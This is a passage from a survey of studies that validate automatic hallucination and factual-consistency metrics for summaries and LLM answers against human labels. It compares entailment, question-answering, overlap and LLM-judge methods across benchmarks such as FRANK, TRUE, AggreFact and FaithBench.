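| BERTScore | 0.19 | 0.12 |
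| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Question answering | 0.04 | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.43 was somewhat useful. For each article, the researchers picked the summary with the highest entailment score from the four systems. Of these picks, 31.5% were faithful, compared with 26.9% of the best single system's summaries.

Entailment agreed less well with the labels for factual correctness. One likely reason is that the metric uses only the article, so it tends to penalise true information that the article doesn't contain. But only 3% to 8% of each system's summaries were unfaithful but true, so this probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

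The near-zero result for question answering surprised the researchers, who suspected that several problems compounded each other:

1. The question generator had learned from human-written text, but here it had to work with machine-written summaries.
2. When a summary contained a hallucination, the generator could build it into the question. One partly hallucinated summary described Leeds United coming from behind to beat Huddersfield Town in the first round of the EFL Cup. The generator asked which team Leeds beat in that round, and the answering model still found "Huddersfield Town" in the article.
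3. Matching answers are poor evidence of faithfulness for such short, heavily reworded summaries. Another summary blamed the collapse of a coal mine on "the loss of a coal mine". The question was what type of mine had collapsed, and "coal" was the right answer, but it did not test the false part.

The small number of questions may also have mattered. The generator produced 3,704 questions for the 2,500 summaries, or about 1.5 each, so many scores must have depended on a single question.

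### Opposite results from similar data

In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) found almost the reverse. Their metric, also called FEQA, works much like Wang and colleagues' question-answering metric, QAGS. They tested FEQA on 748 sentences from CNN/DM summaries and 286 from XSum summaries. Five systems had written the sentences, and crowd workers had labelled them.

FEQA's Pearson correlation with the faithfulness labels was 0.32 on CNN/DM and 0.26 on XSum. Entailment's correlations were only 0.03 and −0.06. ROUGE-1, calculated against the source instead of a reference, had a weak correlation on CNN/DM (0.12) and none on XSum (−0.03).

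The two studies used different entailment models. Durmus and colleagues used an older, off-the-shelf recurrent model that was easily misled by related wording. In one example, the source sentence described hospital staff in Wrexham as under "considerable pressure". The model gave a 73% probability that this sentence entailed a summary claiming that inspectors had rated a ward there "inadequate".

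Durmus and colleagues also used different sentences. They removed any that copied a passage from the source word for word, then had annotators screen out meaningless ones such as "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3". This filtering may have made question generation easier. In a manual check of 100 questions, about 94% were mostly grammatical and correct, which suggests that a question generator can work well on machine-written text.

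Koto, Baldwin and Lau (2020), in *FFCI*, ran other metrics on the 2,000 system summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labelled, keeping the data fixed while changing the metric. They rebuilt QAGS with up to 50 questions per summary and discarded any question that the answering model could not answer correctly from the text it was generated from. This version had a Spearman correlation of 0.27 with faithfulness, compared with 0.04 for the original question-answering metric. Much of the weak result that Maynez and colleagues reported was therefore due to their implementation, although 0.27 is still well below the 0.43 for entailment.

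Koto and colleagues also found that a metric's correlation with faithfulness depends heavily on which text the summary is compared with. ROUGE-1 between a summary and the full article had a correlation of −0.03 with faithfulness. When they compared the summary with each source sentence separately and averaged the two best ROUGE-1 scores, the correlation rose to 0.36. A one-sentence summary shares only a small part of a long article's vocabulary whether or not it is faithful, so overlap with the full article is a poor measure of faithfulness.

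BERTScore improved even more. A metric can take its embeddings from any layer of a language model. With the recommended model and layer, the sentence-by-sentence version of BERTScore had a correlation of 0.18. Koto and colleagues tried the layers of 19 models and found a setting that reached 0.47, the highest correlation in any of these studies of XSum. But they chose the setting on the same summaries they used to report the result, so the correlation would probably be lower on new summaries.

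### FRANK and the types of error

By 2021, there were several competing metrics but no common test for them, so Pagnoni and colleagues built FRANK, a set of 2,250 labelled summaries. Five systems wrote the 1,250 CNN/DM summaries and four wrote the 1,000 XSum summaries. Three crowd workers who had passed a qualification test judged each sentence and chose a category for each error. A summary's human score is the average over its sentences.

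The error categories form three groups. Semantic frame errors concern a single statement of who did what, where and when. Discourse errors concern how statements connect. Verifiability errors make it impossible to check a statement against the source. The examples below come from a text about the first Ebola vaccine, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2019.

| Group | Error | Example of a wrong summary |
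|---|---|---|
| Semantic frame | Predicate (wrong action or relation) | The FDA rejected the vaccine |
| Semantic frame | Entity (wrong person or thing) | The FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 |
| Semantic frame | Circumstance (wrong time, place or manner) | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014 |
| Discourse | Coreference | "They" appears with nobody for it to refer to |
| Discourse | Link between statements | Scientists ran the trials before sequencing the virus's DNA |
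| Verifiability | Out of article | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine |
| Verifiability | Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to understand |

The most common errors were entity and coreference errors in CNN/DM summaries, and out-of-article and entity errors in XSum summaries. XSum had almost no discourse errors because its summaries are only one sentence long.

The FRANK comparison included two metrics related to entailment. FactCC is a classifier trained on CNN/DM texts with artificial errors, such as swapped names or pronouns. DAE checks whether the source supports each grammatical link between words in the summary, such as the link between a verb and its subject. The table gives partial correlations with the human scores, which control for differences between systems and between datasets.

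| Metric | CNN/DM, Pearson | CNN/DM, Spearman | XSum, Pearson | XSum, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| DAE | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| QAGS | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| FEQA | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On all the summaries together, the highest Pearson correlation was 0.27, for BERTScore, and the highest Spearman correlation was 0.30, for FactCC. These figures most clearly support the view that agreement is weak. The ranking was also the reverse of the one in the FEQA study, since both question-answering metrics had correlations near zero. The use of partial correlations may explain some of the change. Durmus and colleagues pooled sentences from several systems, so a metric could do well in their study partly by reflecting which systems made more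 errors.

Pagnoni and colleagues conclude that the entailment metrics work much better on CNN/DM than on XSum, perhaps because they miss out-of-article errors. The Pearson correlations support this, but the Spearman correlations mostly don't. FactCC's Spearman correlation drops only from 0.33 on CNN/DM to 0.25 on XSum, and DAE's rises slightly. DAE was also at a disadvantage on CNN/DM because its limit of 128 tokens for the article and summary combined cut off most of a typical article.

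To find out which errors each metric detects, the researchers removed one group of errors at a time and recalculated the correlation. If the correlation dropped, the metric had been detecting errors of that kind.

| Metric | Errors it detected best | Errors it missed |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Verifiability | Semantic frame, most discourse errors |
| BERTScore | Verifiability | Most semantic frame errors |
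| FEQA | Verifiability, but only weakly | Semantic frame, discourse |
| QAGS | Semantic frame | Discourse |
| FactCC | Semantic frame, verifiability | Discourse |
| DAE | All three groups | None of the groups as a whole |

FactCC was the best metric for semantic frame errors, and DAE was the best for discourse errors. QAGS and FEQA ask questions about names and noun phrases, which rarely test how two sentences connect, and this may explain their results on discourse errors. FactCC had seen swapped pronouns in training, but this evidently did not prepare it for the coreference errors that real systems make. The evidence on discourse errors is weaker than the rest because they were much rarer than entity errors, so removing them could not change a correlation very much.

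### From correlation to classification

The next large comparison, *TRUE* (2022), dropped correlation. It argues that a correlation is little help to someone who has to accept or reject individual texts, because it does not show how many errors a metric catches or how many good texts it wrongly flags. FRANK correlated scores for individual summaries, although *TRUE* includes it among earlier work focused on system-level correlations. The practical objection applies to summary-level correlations too.

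*TRUE* converts the labels in 11 datasets to yes or no. Five of the datasets contain summaries, three contain dialogue, two contain claims to check against evidence, and one contains paraphrases. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for five of the 12 metrics. The entailment model is T5-11B, which has 11 billion parameters, far more than the models in the earlier studies. The question-answering metric Q² uses the same model.

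| Dataset | Entailment | SummaC | Q² | BERTScore | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK (671 summaries) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.843 | 0.761 |
| SummEval (1,600) | 0.805 | 0.817 | 0.788 | 0.772 | 0.614 |
| QAGS labels, CNN/DM (235) | 0.821 | 0.809 | 0.835 | 0.691 | 0.638 |
| QAGS labels, XSum (239) | 0.838 | 0.781 | 0.709 | 0.495 | 0.511 |
| XSum summaries from 2020 (2,500) | 0.779 | 0.713 | 0.687 | 0.628 | 0.462 |
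| Average of nine datasets | 0.815 | 0.814 | 0.807 | 0.714 | 0.638 |

The average leaves out the two fact-checking datasets because SummaC's model was trained on some of the same material. Question answering now did about as well as entailment on average, though not on XSum. A larger model seems to have helped, since using a smaller T5 lowered the entailment metric's average from 0.815 to 0.768. The best metrics also made different mistakes, and averaging the scores of the top three gave an AUC of 0.860, higher than any of them alone.

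These figures look much better than the correlations from 2020 and 2021, but part of the difference is the scale. If a metric's scores have no ties and a share p of the texts is consistent, then

$$\rho=(2\,\text{AUC}-1)\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

where ρ is the Spearman correlation with the yes-or-no labels. In the last set of XSum summaries, which are those of Maynez and colleagues, only 10.2% count as consistent. The entailment metric's AUC of 0.779 is therefore equivalent to a Spearman correlation of about 0.29. If half the summaries were consistent, the same AUC would correspond to 0.48.

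The 0.29 cannot be compared directly with the 0.43 from the original study, because *TRUE* combined the annotators' judgements differently. Maynez and colleagues required all three annotators to agree, and 23% of the summaries counted as faithful. *TRUE* took a majority vote on whether a summary contained any hallucination, and 10% counted as faithful.

The FRANK results may also overstate the metrics' accuracy. Simple word overlap has an AUC of 0.761 on FRANK but does much worse on the two sets of QAGS labels, one for CNN/DM and one for XSum. *TRUE* did not adjust for the different error rates of these two sources in FRANK, so some of the apparent accuracy could come from distinguishing CNN/DM summaries from XSum summaries.

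The researchers read 180 texts that at least one of the three best metrics had misclassified. Some of the human labels were wrong, but the metrics also had recognisable weaknesses. In 21 cases they missed a subtle error in a text that was mostly right. For instance, all three accepted a claim that "philately" is a French word, when the source described it as the English version of a French word. Scoring each text by its lowest sentence or question score, instead of the average, would catch more of these errors but also reject more good texts.

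In dialogue, the metrics sometimes flagged personal remarks such as "I've never heard of stamps". All three metrics were less accurate when the source was longer than 200 tokens, but the entailment metric and Q² still had AUCs above 0.825 for sources of more than 500 tokens.

### Newer summarisers, harder errors

*TRUE* treated each dataset as a whole, even though some of them mix summaries from systems of very different quality. Tang and colleagues suspected that this made metrics look better than they were. Their benchmark, AggreFact, divides the summaries from its nine datasets into three groups by the system that wrote them:

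- Old systems, which mostly predate the use of transformers for summarisation.
- Early transformers, such as summarisers based on BERT or GPT-2.
- The newer fine-tuned models BART, T5 and PEGASUS.

In the CNN/DM test set, 70% of the summaries came from old systems, so a single overall score would mainly reflect how well a metric catches old systems' errors. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent, with thresholds tuned for each dataset and group. QuestEval and QAFactEval are question-answering metrics. The last two rows show results for ChatGPT, which gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a rating of one to five stars.

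| Metric | CNN/DM, old | CNN/DM, early transformers | CNN/DM, newer | XSum, old | XSum, early transformers | XSum, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 | – | – | 73.1 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| SummaC, untrained version | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 56.1 |
| SummaC, trained version | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
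| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 69.2 | 62.6 |
| ChatGPT, stars | 71.2 | 65.8 | 55.8 | 53.8 | 70.6 | 57.7 |

On CNN/DM, the first five metrics scored about 10 points lower on average for the newer models than for the old systems. QAFactEval, which ranked first on the old systems, fell from 80.3% to 61.6%. Across all nine methods in the study, which included two more ChatGPT prompts, the average drop was 13 points. Tang and colleagues think the main reason is that old systems made obvious errors, such as repetition, while newer models make subtler ones.

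Differences between annotators are unlikely to explain the drop. Many of the old and newer summaries belong to different datasets with different annotators, but FRANK and SummEval each contain a reasonable number of both kinds. The average for the same five metrics fell from 71% to 61% within FRANK and from 74% to 64% within SummEval, although a few individual metrics held steady.

On XSum, most metrics did about as well on the newer models' summaries as on the older systems', or slightly better, but few did well on either. DAE reached 73.1% on the newer summaries, helped by training on human-labelled XSum summaries. The table omits its other XSum results because DAE had trained on some of the summaries used in those tests.

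No metric was best in all six columns of the table, and five different metrics have the top scores. The type of error did not give a simple rule for choosing between them either. The untrained version of SummaC flagged 82% of the CNN/DM summaries whose only error was a noun phrase from outside the source, but 49% of such summaries on XSum. A developer could not safely conclude from the CNN/DM figure alone that SummaC is good at finding invented names.

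### Long documents

Most news articles are short enough for a model to process in one go, but Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, tested metrics on summaries of longer documents. These were scientific papers and US government reports, averaging more than 6,000 tokens. They used versions of BART and PEGASUS to write the summaries, and three annotators labelled 204 summaries from each collection, sentence by sentence, using FRANK's error categories. About 35% of the summaries of papers and 81% of the summaries of reports contained factual errors.

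The most successful metric was BARTScore, which works differently from the others. It uses a summarisation model to calculate how probable the summary is, given the source:

$$\text{BARTScore}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},d)$$

Here d is the source, y_t is the summary's t-th token, y_{<t} are the tokens before it, and m is the number of tokens. A low score means the summarisation model would have been unlikely to write that summary itself. The table shows Pearson correlations with the human factual consistency scores.

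| Metric | Scientific papers | Government reports |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore, fine-tuned on the same kind of document | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| SummaC | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| FactCC | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| FEQA | 0.06 | −0.08 |
| Entailment by the whole text | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| ROUGE-1 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

Whole-text entailment was the best metric in the 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues, but it failed completely here. The comparison is somewhat unfair to it and to FEQA. Neither could process such long documents, so Koh and colleagues gave them only selected sentences from the source, which may have left out the evidence for a correct statement. SummaC works sentence by sentence, so it didn't need this workaround.

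BARTScore's correlation with human judgement depended heavily on its fine-tuning data. On the government reports, the correlation was 0.51 after fine-tuning on government reports but only 0.19 after fine-tuning on scientific papers. With about 200 summaries in each collection, the estimates are imprecise. A correlation of 0.32, for example, has a 95% interval of about 0.19 to 0.44.

BARTScore and SummaC missed different kinds of error. BARTScore was weak on entity errors, perhaps because a summarisation model still assigns a high probability to a closely related name. SummaC detected entity errors well but not wrong links between sentences, because it scores each sentence separately. Averaging the two metrics raised the correlations to 0.38 and 0.59. The benefit of combining metrics, also found in *TRUE*, is one of the few findings to hold across different texts and measures.

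### Using these results today

All the summaries in these studies came from models that researchers had trained or fine-tuned for summarisation. The most advanced were BART, T5 and PEGASUS, which date from 2019 and 2020. Tang and colleagues left ChatGPT summaries to future work, but they cited a warning from Goyal, Li and Durrett, who studied GPT-3 summaries in 2022. People preferred the GPT-3 summaries to those by fine-tuned models, and existing metrics could not reliably detect errors in the GPT-3 summaries.

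The rankings are therefore evidence only about the metrics and texts tested. QAFactEval was better than DAE at judging older systems' CNN/DM summaries, but its 80.3% accuracy there is not a sensible estimate of its accuracy on a current model's output. Developers also cannot correct the figure by subtracting 10 points for each new generation of models, since accuracy on XSum did not follow that pattern. Tang and colleagues recommended "living" benchmarks, to which researchers would keep adding labelled summaries from new models.

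## Comparisons on answers and summaries by large language models

More recent validation studies mostly use text written by large language models rather than by fine-tuned summarisers. Their results vary even more than those of older studies. On one set of summaries, none of 12 detectors had a balanced accuracy above 58%, while in another study an LLM judge agreed with human labels on 94% of texts. Better judges explain part of the difference, but much of it comes from how researchers chose the texts and collected the labels.

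### The same metrics on different datasets

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six metrics with existing labels on five sets of responses. Three sets come from Begin, a benchmark of conversations in which a system has to answer from a passage of background knowledge. GPT-2, T5 and two other early models wrote those responses. The other two, one of dialogue and one of question answering, come from HaluEval. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers on request, so the labels reflect what it was asked to write rather than a human judgement.

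The metrics included Q², a version of BERTScore that compares the response with the background passage, an entailment-style classifier trained on dialogue (Critic), and a pretrained model that scores consistency (UniEval). The LLM judge, labelled GPT-4 in the paper, was GPT-4o-mini. An ensemble combined the other five metrics.

| Dataset | Critic | LLM judge | UniEval | BERTScore | Q² | Ensemble |
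|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU-DoG | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Begin, TopicalChat | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Begin, Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
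| Average, weighted F1 for all | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

Apart from the last row, the table mixes two measures. Critic and the LLM judge give yes-or-no labels, so their scores are weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two labels, weighted by how common each label is. The scores for the other four metrics are areas under the precision-recall curve. The averages therefore don't give a fair ranking. When every metric is scored by weighted F1, the LLM judge still comes first, but Q² drops from third to fifth.

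Weighted F1 can also be misleading when most texts contain errors, because a metric can score well by flagging nearly all of them. In the TopicalChat set, about 82% of the responses are hallucinated. Kulkarni and colleagues converted UniEval's scores to labels with the threshold that gave the highest weighted F1. UniEval then flagged 3,804 of the 3,805 responses and scored 0.74, higher than the LLM judge's 0.71, without distinguishing good responses from bad ones. The ensemble also flagged 3,804 responses.

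Critic scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on Begin, but this good result did not transfer to HaluEval, where it scored only 0.49 and 0.53 and random guessing would score about 0.5. The change from dialogue to question answering can't fully explain the drop, because Critic's lowest score was on HaluEval's dialogue.

The metrics also correlated weakly with one another, and on Begin, UniEval's scores had a moderate negative correlation with the LLM judge's. This suggests that the metrics don't all measure the same thing reasonably well.

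Kulkarni and colleagues also ran the metrics on responses by 37 language models, but nobody labelled those responses. That larger experiment shows how the scores change with a model's size or settings, but not whether people would agree with them. For example, the Gemma models often declined to answer, so they scored low on BERTScore but high on Critic and the LLM judge.

### Texts on which the metrics disagree

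Researchers who develop hallucination detectors need correctness labels for thousands of answers, and many get them from ROUGE rather than from human annotators. A common rule counts an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests this method on 200 answers by Mistral-7B to questions that people typed into Google. Three annotators judged each answer.

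Agreement with the annotators was 0.14 for ROUGE and 0.72 for an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini. The paper doesn't name the measure, but the published figures fit Cohen's kappa if 70 of the 200 answers were wrong. In that case, both methods caught 67 of the 70 wrong answers, but ROUGE also flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers as wrong, while the judge flagged 24. One passage in the paper describes the opposite problem, high precision but missed hallucinations, which contradicts the paper's table.

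Most of ROUGE's mistakes came from long answers. For a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the reference answer was "1813". A full sentence giving the author and the year shares one word with the reference and scores about 0.15, so ROUGE counts it as a hallucination. ROUGE can also miss a wrong answer that shares words with the reference, as when "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against "24 episodes".

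The kappa of 0.14 doesn't estimate how often ROUGE is wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. When they compared ROUGE with the judge's labels on three whole datasets, its AUC was 0.83 for Mistral's answers and 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B's. These scores were higher than those of BERTScore, BLEU, SummaC or UniEval. Although the labels come from an LLM rather than from people, the results suggest that ROUGE ranks answers fairly sensibly.

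The fixed threshold causes much of the disagreement. On the Google questions, Mistral's accuracy was 7.8% by ROUGE and 39.0% by the judge. Adding five sample questions with short answers to the prompt changed the figures to 20.9% and 35.8%. With the same examples, Llama's figures were almost equal, at 28.1% and 29.2%.

Bad labels can also make a detector look better than it is. One detector uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable an answer is under the model that generated it. On Mistral's answers to the Google questions, its AUC was 0.85 with ROUGE labels and 0.58 with the judge's labels, a drop of 31% (the paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure). Answer length alone had an AUC of 0.93 with ROUGE labels and 0.63 with the judge's, so a detector could do well under ROUGE largely by flagging long answers.

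For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) also selected texts on which automatic methods disagreed. They ran five detectors on summaries by ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept source passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, then labelled the 660 summaries in the final benchmark.

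The balanced accuracy of the 12 detectors ranged from 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 58% for GPT-4-Turbo. Scores were near 50% partly because the texts were chosen for disagreement among five detectors. If two detectors disagree on every text, exactly one is right each time, so their accuracies must add up to 100%, however good they are on other texts. With five detectors, the effect is similar but weaker. The selection doesn't fully explain the low scores, because the three versions of MiniCheck were not among those five and still scored only 51% to 55%.

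FaithBench's annotators could label a hallucination "benign" if the source didn't support it but common sense or general knowledge did. The benchmark counts benign hallucinations as acceptable, so a detector that strictly checks for support in the source is scored as wrong when it flags them. It counts "questionable" cases, on which people might reasonably differ, as hallucinations. In the first round, before the annotators discussed their differences, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance.

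Later judges did much better on FaithBench. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports a balanced accuracy of 79.5% for GPT-4o and 84.0% for o3-mini using FaithJudge, which gives the judge human-annotated examples. GPT-4o had scored 56% with a plain prompt. The two versions of the benchmark differ slightly in size, so the comparison is inexact, but LLM judges can clearly score higher than they did at first.

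### Prompted and natural hallucinations

A cheaper way to collect errors is to ask a model to make some. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on these prompted errors and on natural errors, which models made while trying to answer properly. The prompted errors came from HaluEval, and the natural ones came from datasets including RAGTruth and the paper's own benchmark, TRIVIA+. These three datasets all involve answering questions from supplied documents, as in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system searches for relevant text and gives it to the model.

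TRIVIA+ contains 3,224 answers from three language models, and 35% of the answers are unfaithful. Its sources average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. Up to six annotators labelled each answer, sentence by sentence. To find more errors, Chen and colleagues chose questions for which one model's answer shared very few words with the reference, so the sample isn't random, but they didn't ask the models to make mistakes.

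The table compares three detectors. The first is a version of Mistral-7B that the researchers fine-tuned on labelled answers. The second is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a plain LLM judge. The third is SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies with other generated answers and here also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Detector | HaluEval, F1 | HaluEval, AUC | RAGTruth, F1 | RAGTruth, AUC | TRIVIA+, F1 | TRIVIA+, AUC |
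|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.671 | 0.871 | 0.663 | 0.777 |
| LLM judge | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.617 | 0.825 | 0.694 | 0.766 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.869 | 0.906 | 0.346 | 0.586 | 0.675 | 0.795 |

The fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 99.6% on prompted hallucinations but only 66% to 67% on natural ones. When Chen and colleagues plotted embeddings of the texts, HaluEval's false answers formed a separate group, while the natural hallucinations were mixed in with the faithful answers. A trained classifier can probably recognise many of HaluEval's false answers from how they are written, without checking them against the source.

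F1 exaggerates the drop because it also depends on how common errors are. Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, while the precision and recall figures for RAGTruth imply that only about 18% of its test answers are. A detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67 on HaluEval and 0.31 on RAGTruth.

The LLM judge's F1 fell from 0.825 to 0.617 between these two datasets. The difference in their error rates explains the whole drop, since the judge's AUC, which equals balanced accuracy for a yes-or-no judge, rose slightly. The switch to natural errors did hurt the fine-tuned model, whose AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.871.

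The plain judge had the highest F1 of all the methods on TRIVIA+, even though Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model on the test data, which tends to inflate their scores. Adding examples to the judge's prompt, or running the prompt through an automatic optimiser, didn't improve its F1 on TRIVIA+. Long sources were difficult for every detector. The judge's F1 fell from 0.72 for sources of 1,000 to 5,000 characters to 0.62 for longer ones, and the fine-tuned model's fell from 0.70 to 0.50.

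Another test shows why human labels matter. Chen and colleagues evaluated a judge with three examples in its prompt, and its F1 was 0.93 against labels from an LLM but 0.69 against the human labels. Two similar models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

### The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard

LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark introduced with MiniCheck, avoids some of these problems by combining 11 human-labelled datasets. Its test set has 29,320 claims, each paired with a document that may or may not support it. *HalluGuard* (2025) notes that the benchmark includes real hallucinations by recent language models. Its public leaderboard ranks detectors by balanced accuracy, averaged over the 11 datasets.

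*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the standings on 15 November 2026. The five best published systems scored between 78.5% and 79.5%, with nimble-v4-max in first place. All five are "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.5% for their own product, which combines the answers of three models. They sell the product, but they have released its prediction for every claim, so anyone can check the score.

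The 95% interval for their product runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, which includes the scores of all five leaders, so the ranking among those five means little. The labels are also public, and some of the models may have been trained on them.

The scores behind this average differ widely between datasets. The five leaders scored 89% to 92% on REVEAL, which tests steps in a model's reasoning against evidence. They scored only 59% to 61% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by specialists, and 64% to 68% on the CNN/DM summaries from AggreFact, which are still difficult for the newest detectors. Hobbs and Hinson's product scored 76% on these summaries, but only 57 of the 558 are unsupported, so the interval is wide, at 70% to 83%.

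Models with similar average accuracy can also differ in how often they miss errors and raise false alarms. Hobbs and Hinson tested each of their three models alone on a sample of 2,992 claims. Two had balanced accuracies within a percentage point of each other, but one accepted 90% of the supported claims and caught 68% of the unsupported ones, while the other accepted 80% and caught 80%.

Errors are rare in the RAGTruth part of the benchmark, where 1,269 of 16,371 claims are unsupported. Hobbs and Hinson's product has a balanced accuracy of 88% there, but its success rates imply about 1,150 correct flags and 2,280 false alarms, so only about a third of its flags are correct.

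### Hotel descriptions and other languages

The metric that ranks best in general may not be the best one for an unusual kind of text. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied "hotel highlights", short promotional lines that a language model writes from a hotel's description. Each of their 120 pairs of highlights and descriptions had 19 to 22 usable human judgements. They calculated the Spearman correlation between each metric and the percentage of people who reported an error, rather than taking a majority vote.

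| Metric | Correlation with human judgement |
|---|---|
| Entailment, newer model | 0.67 |
| Word overlap | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 |
| BLEU | 0.51 |
| Similarity of whole-text embeddings (LaBSE) | 0.12 |
| Entailment, older model | 0.08 |

Word overlap, the simplest method, beat every trained metric except the newer entailment model. Its 95% interval is roughly 0.51 to 0.73, so the 120 pairs are too few to show reliably that word overlap is worse than the newer entailment model or better than BERTScore. The gap between the two entailment models is much too large to be due to chance. A developer who had tried only the older model might have concluded that entailment models don't work for hotels.

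The success of word overlap is understandable because it compared the highlight with the source, whereas most uses of ROUGE compare a text with a reference. In one example, a highlight mentions views across the Hudson River, but the source describes a hotel in Dubai. Word overlap can catch an error like this because it introduces words that the source lacks. It would miss an error that reused the source's own words, for instance by dropping a "not".

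The same researchers asked language models to mark the exact wrong words in a second, larger set of highlights. GPT-4o marked 556 passages, and two groups of crowd workers marked about 320 each. The model o3-mini marked very few, but those were accurate. Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that LLMs are unreliable for this task and agree with people less than people agree with each other. Their table supports this for long descriptions. For short ones, GPT-4o agreed with the crowd workers at least as well as the two groups agreed with each other, but the human agreement was very low and many of the workers' marks were wrong.

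There is little evidence for languages other than English. Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2024), in *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation*, generated biographies in 19 languages with the open model BLOOMZ-mt and used Wikipedia articles as the standard. They had human labels only for English and Chinese, and one of the researchers labelled each language.

For these two languages together, entailment had a Pearson correlation of 0.49 with the share of facts in a sentence that Wikipedia supported. The correlation was 0.21 for ROUGE-1 precision and 0.20 for mFACT, a multilingual metric trained to detect hallucinations. Splitting the text into smaller pieces didn't help, as the correlation for entailment fell to 0.35 on sentences containing a single fact. Statements that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted were harder to detect, and an entailment-based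 score designed for them had a correlation of only 0.28 with the human labels.

For the other 17 languages, Kang and colleagues could only compare metrics with each other. One version of the entailment metric checked a biography against Wikipedia, and another checked it against the model's other biographies of the same person. Their scores had a correlation of 0.55 in English but 0.05 in Korean and 0.00 in Romanian. This suggests that at least one version fails in those languages, but the biographies were poor. The Korean ones averaged two tokens, and BLOOMZ-mt usually answered Romanian prompts in another language. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the metrics would do on fluent Korean or Romanian.

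### LLM judges checked by the researchers who use them

The strongest agreement appears in papers that use LLM judges to study something else. They often compare the judge with people on a small sample before using it to score thousands of texts. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which is typical of the better results, reports kappas of 0.80 and 0.86 between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two annotators on 150 random examples, compared with 0.79 between the annotators themselves. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), on hallucinated computer code, reports 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.91 on 138 responses.

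Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, found weaker agreement for short factual answers. The kappa between two people was 0.81, but agreement between a person and the automatic methods was substantially lower overall. These methods included Claude Opus 4.7 and six other LLM judges.

The Gemini judge and the code judge look much better than that. When half the texts contain errors, a kappa of 0.8 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 90%, well above the leaders' average on LLM-AggreFact. These two judges may work well because each has one clearly defined task, but the high figures could also come from how researchers run the checks.

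Small samples are a weakness of these comparisons. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) compares a small Llama judge with human scores on 50 pairs of responses, and reports correlations of 0.60 for extrinsic hallucinations and 0.79 for intrinsic ones. The reported p-values imply 25 pairs of each kind, so the 95% confidence interval for the extrinsic correlation is about 0.27 to 0.80. The sample for the Gemini judge is larger, at 150 examples, but the first annotator labelled only about 40 of them as hallucinations.

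A judge with a high kappa can still make a consistent error. The Gemini judge caught every hallucination that the first annotator marked, but that annotator rejected a quarter of the judge's flags. The judge would therefore overstate the hallucination rate by a third against the first annotator's labels and by 8% against the second's. Either error could matter in a paper whose main result is a hallucination rate.

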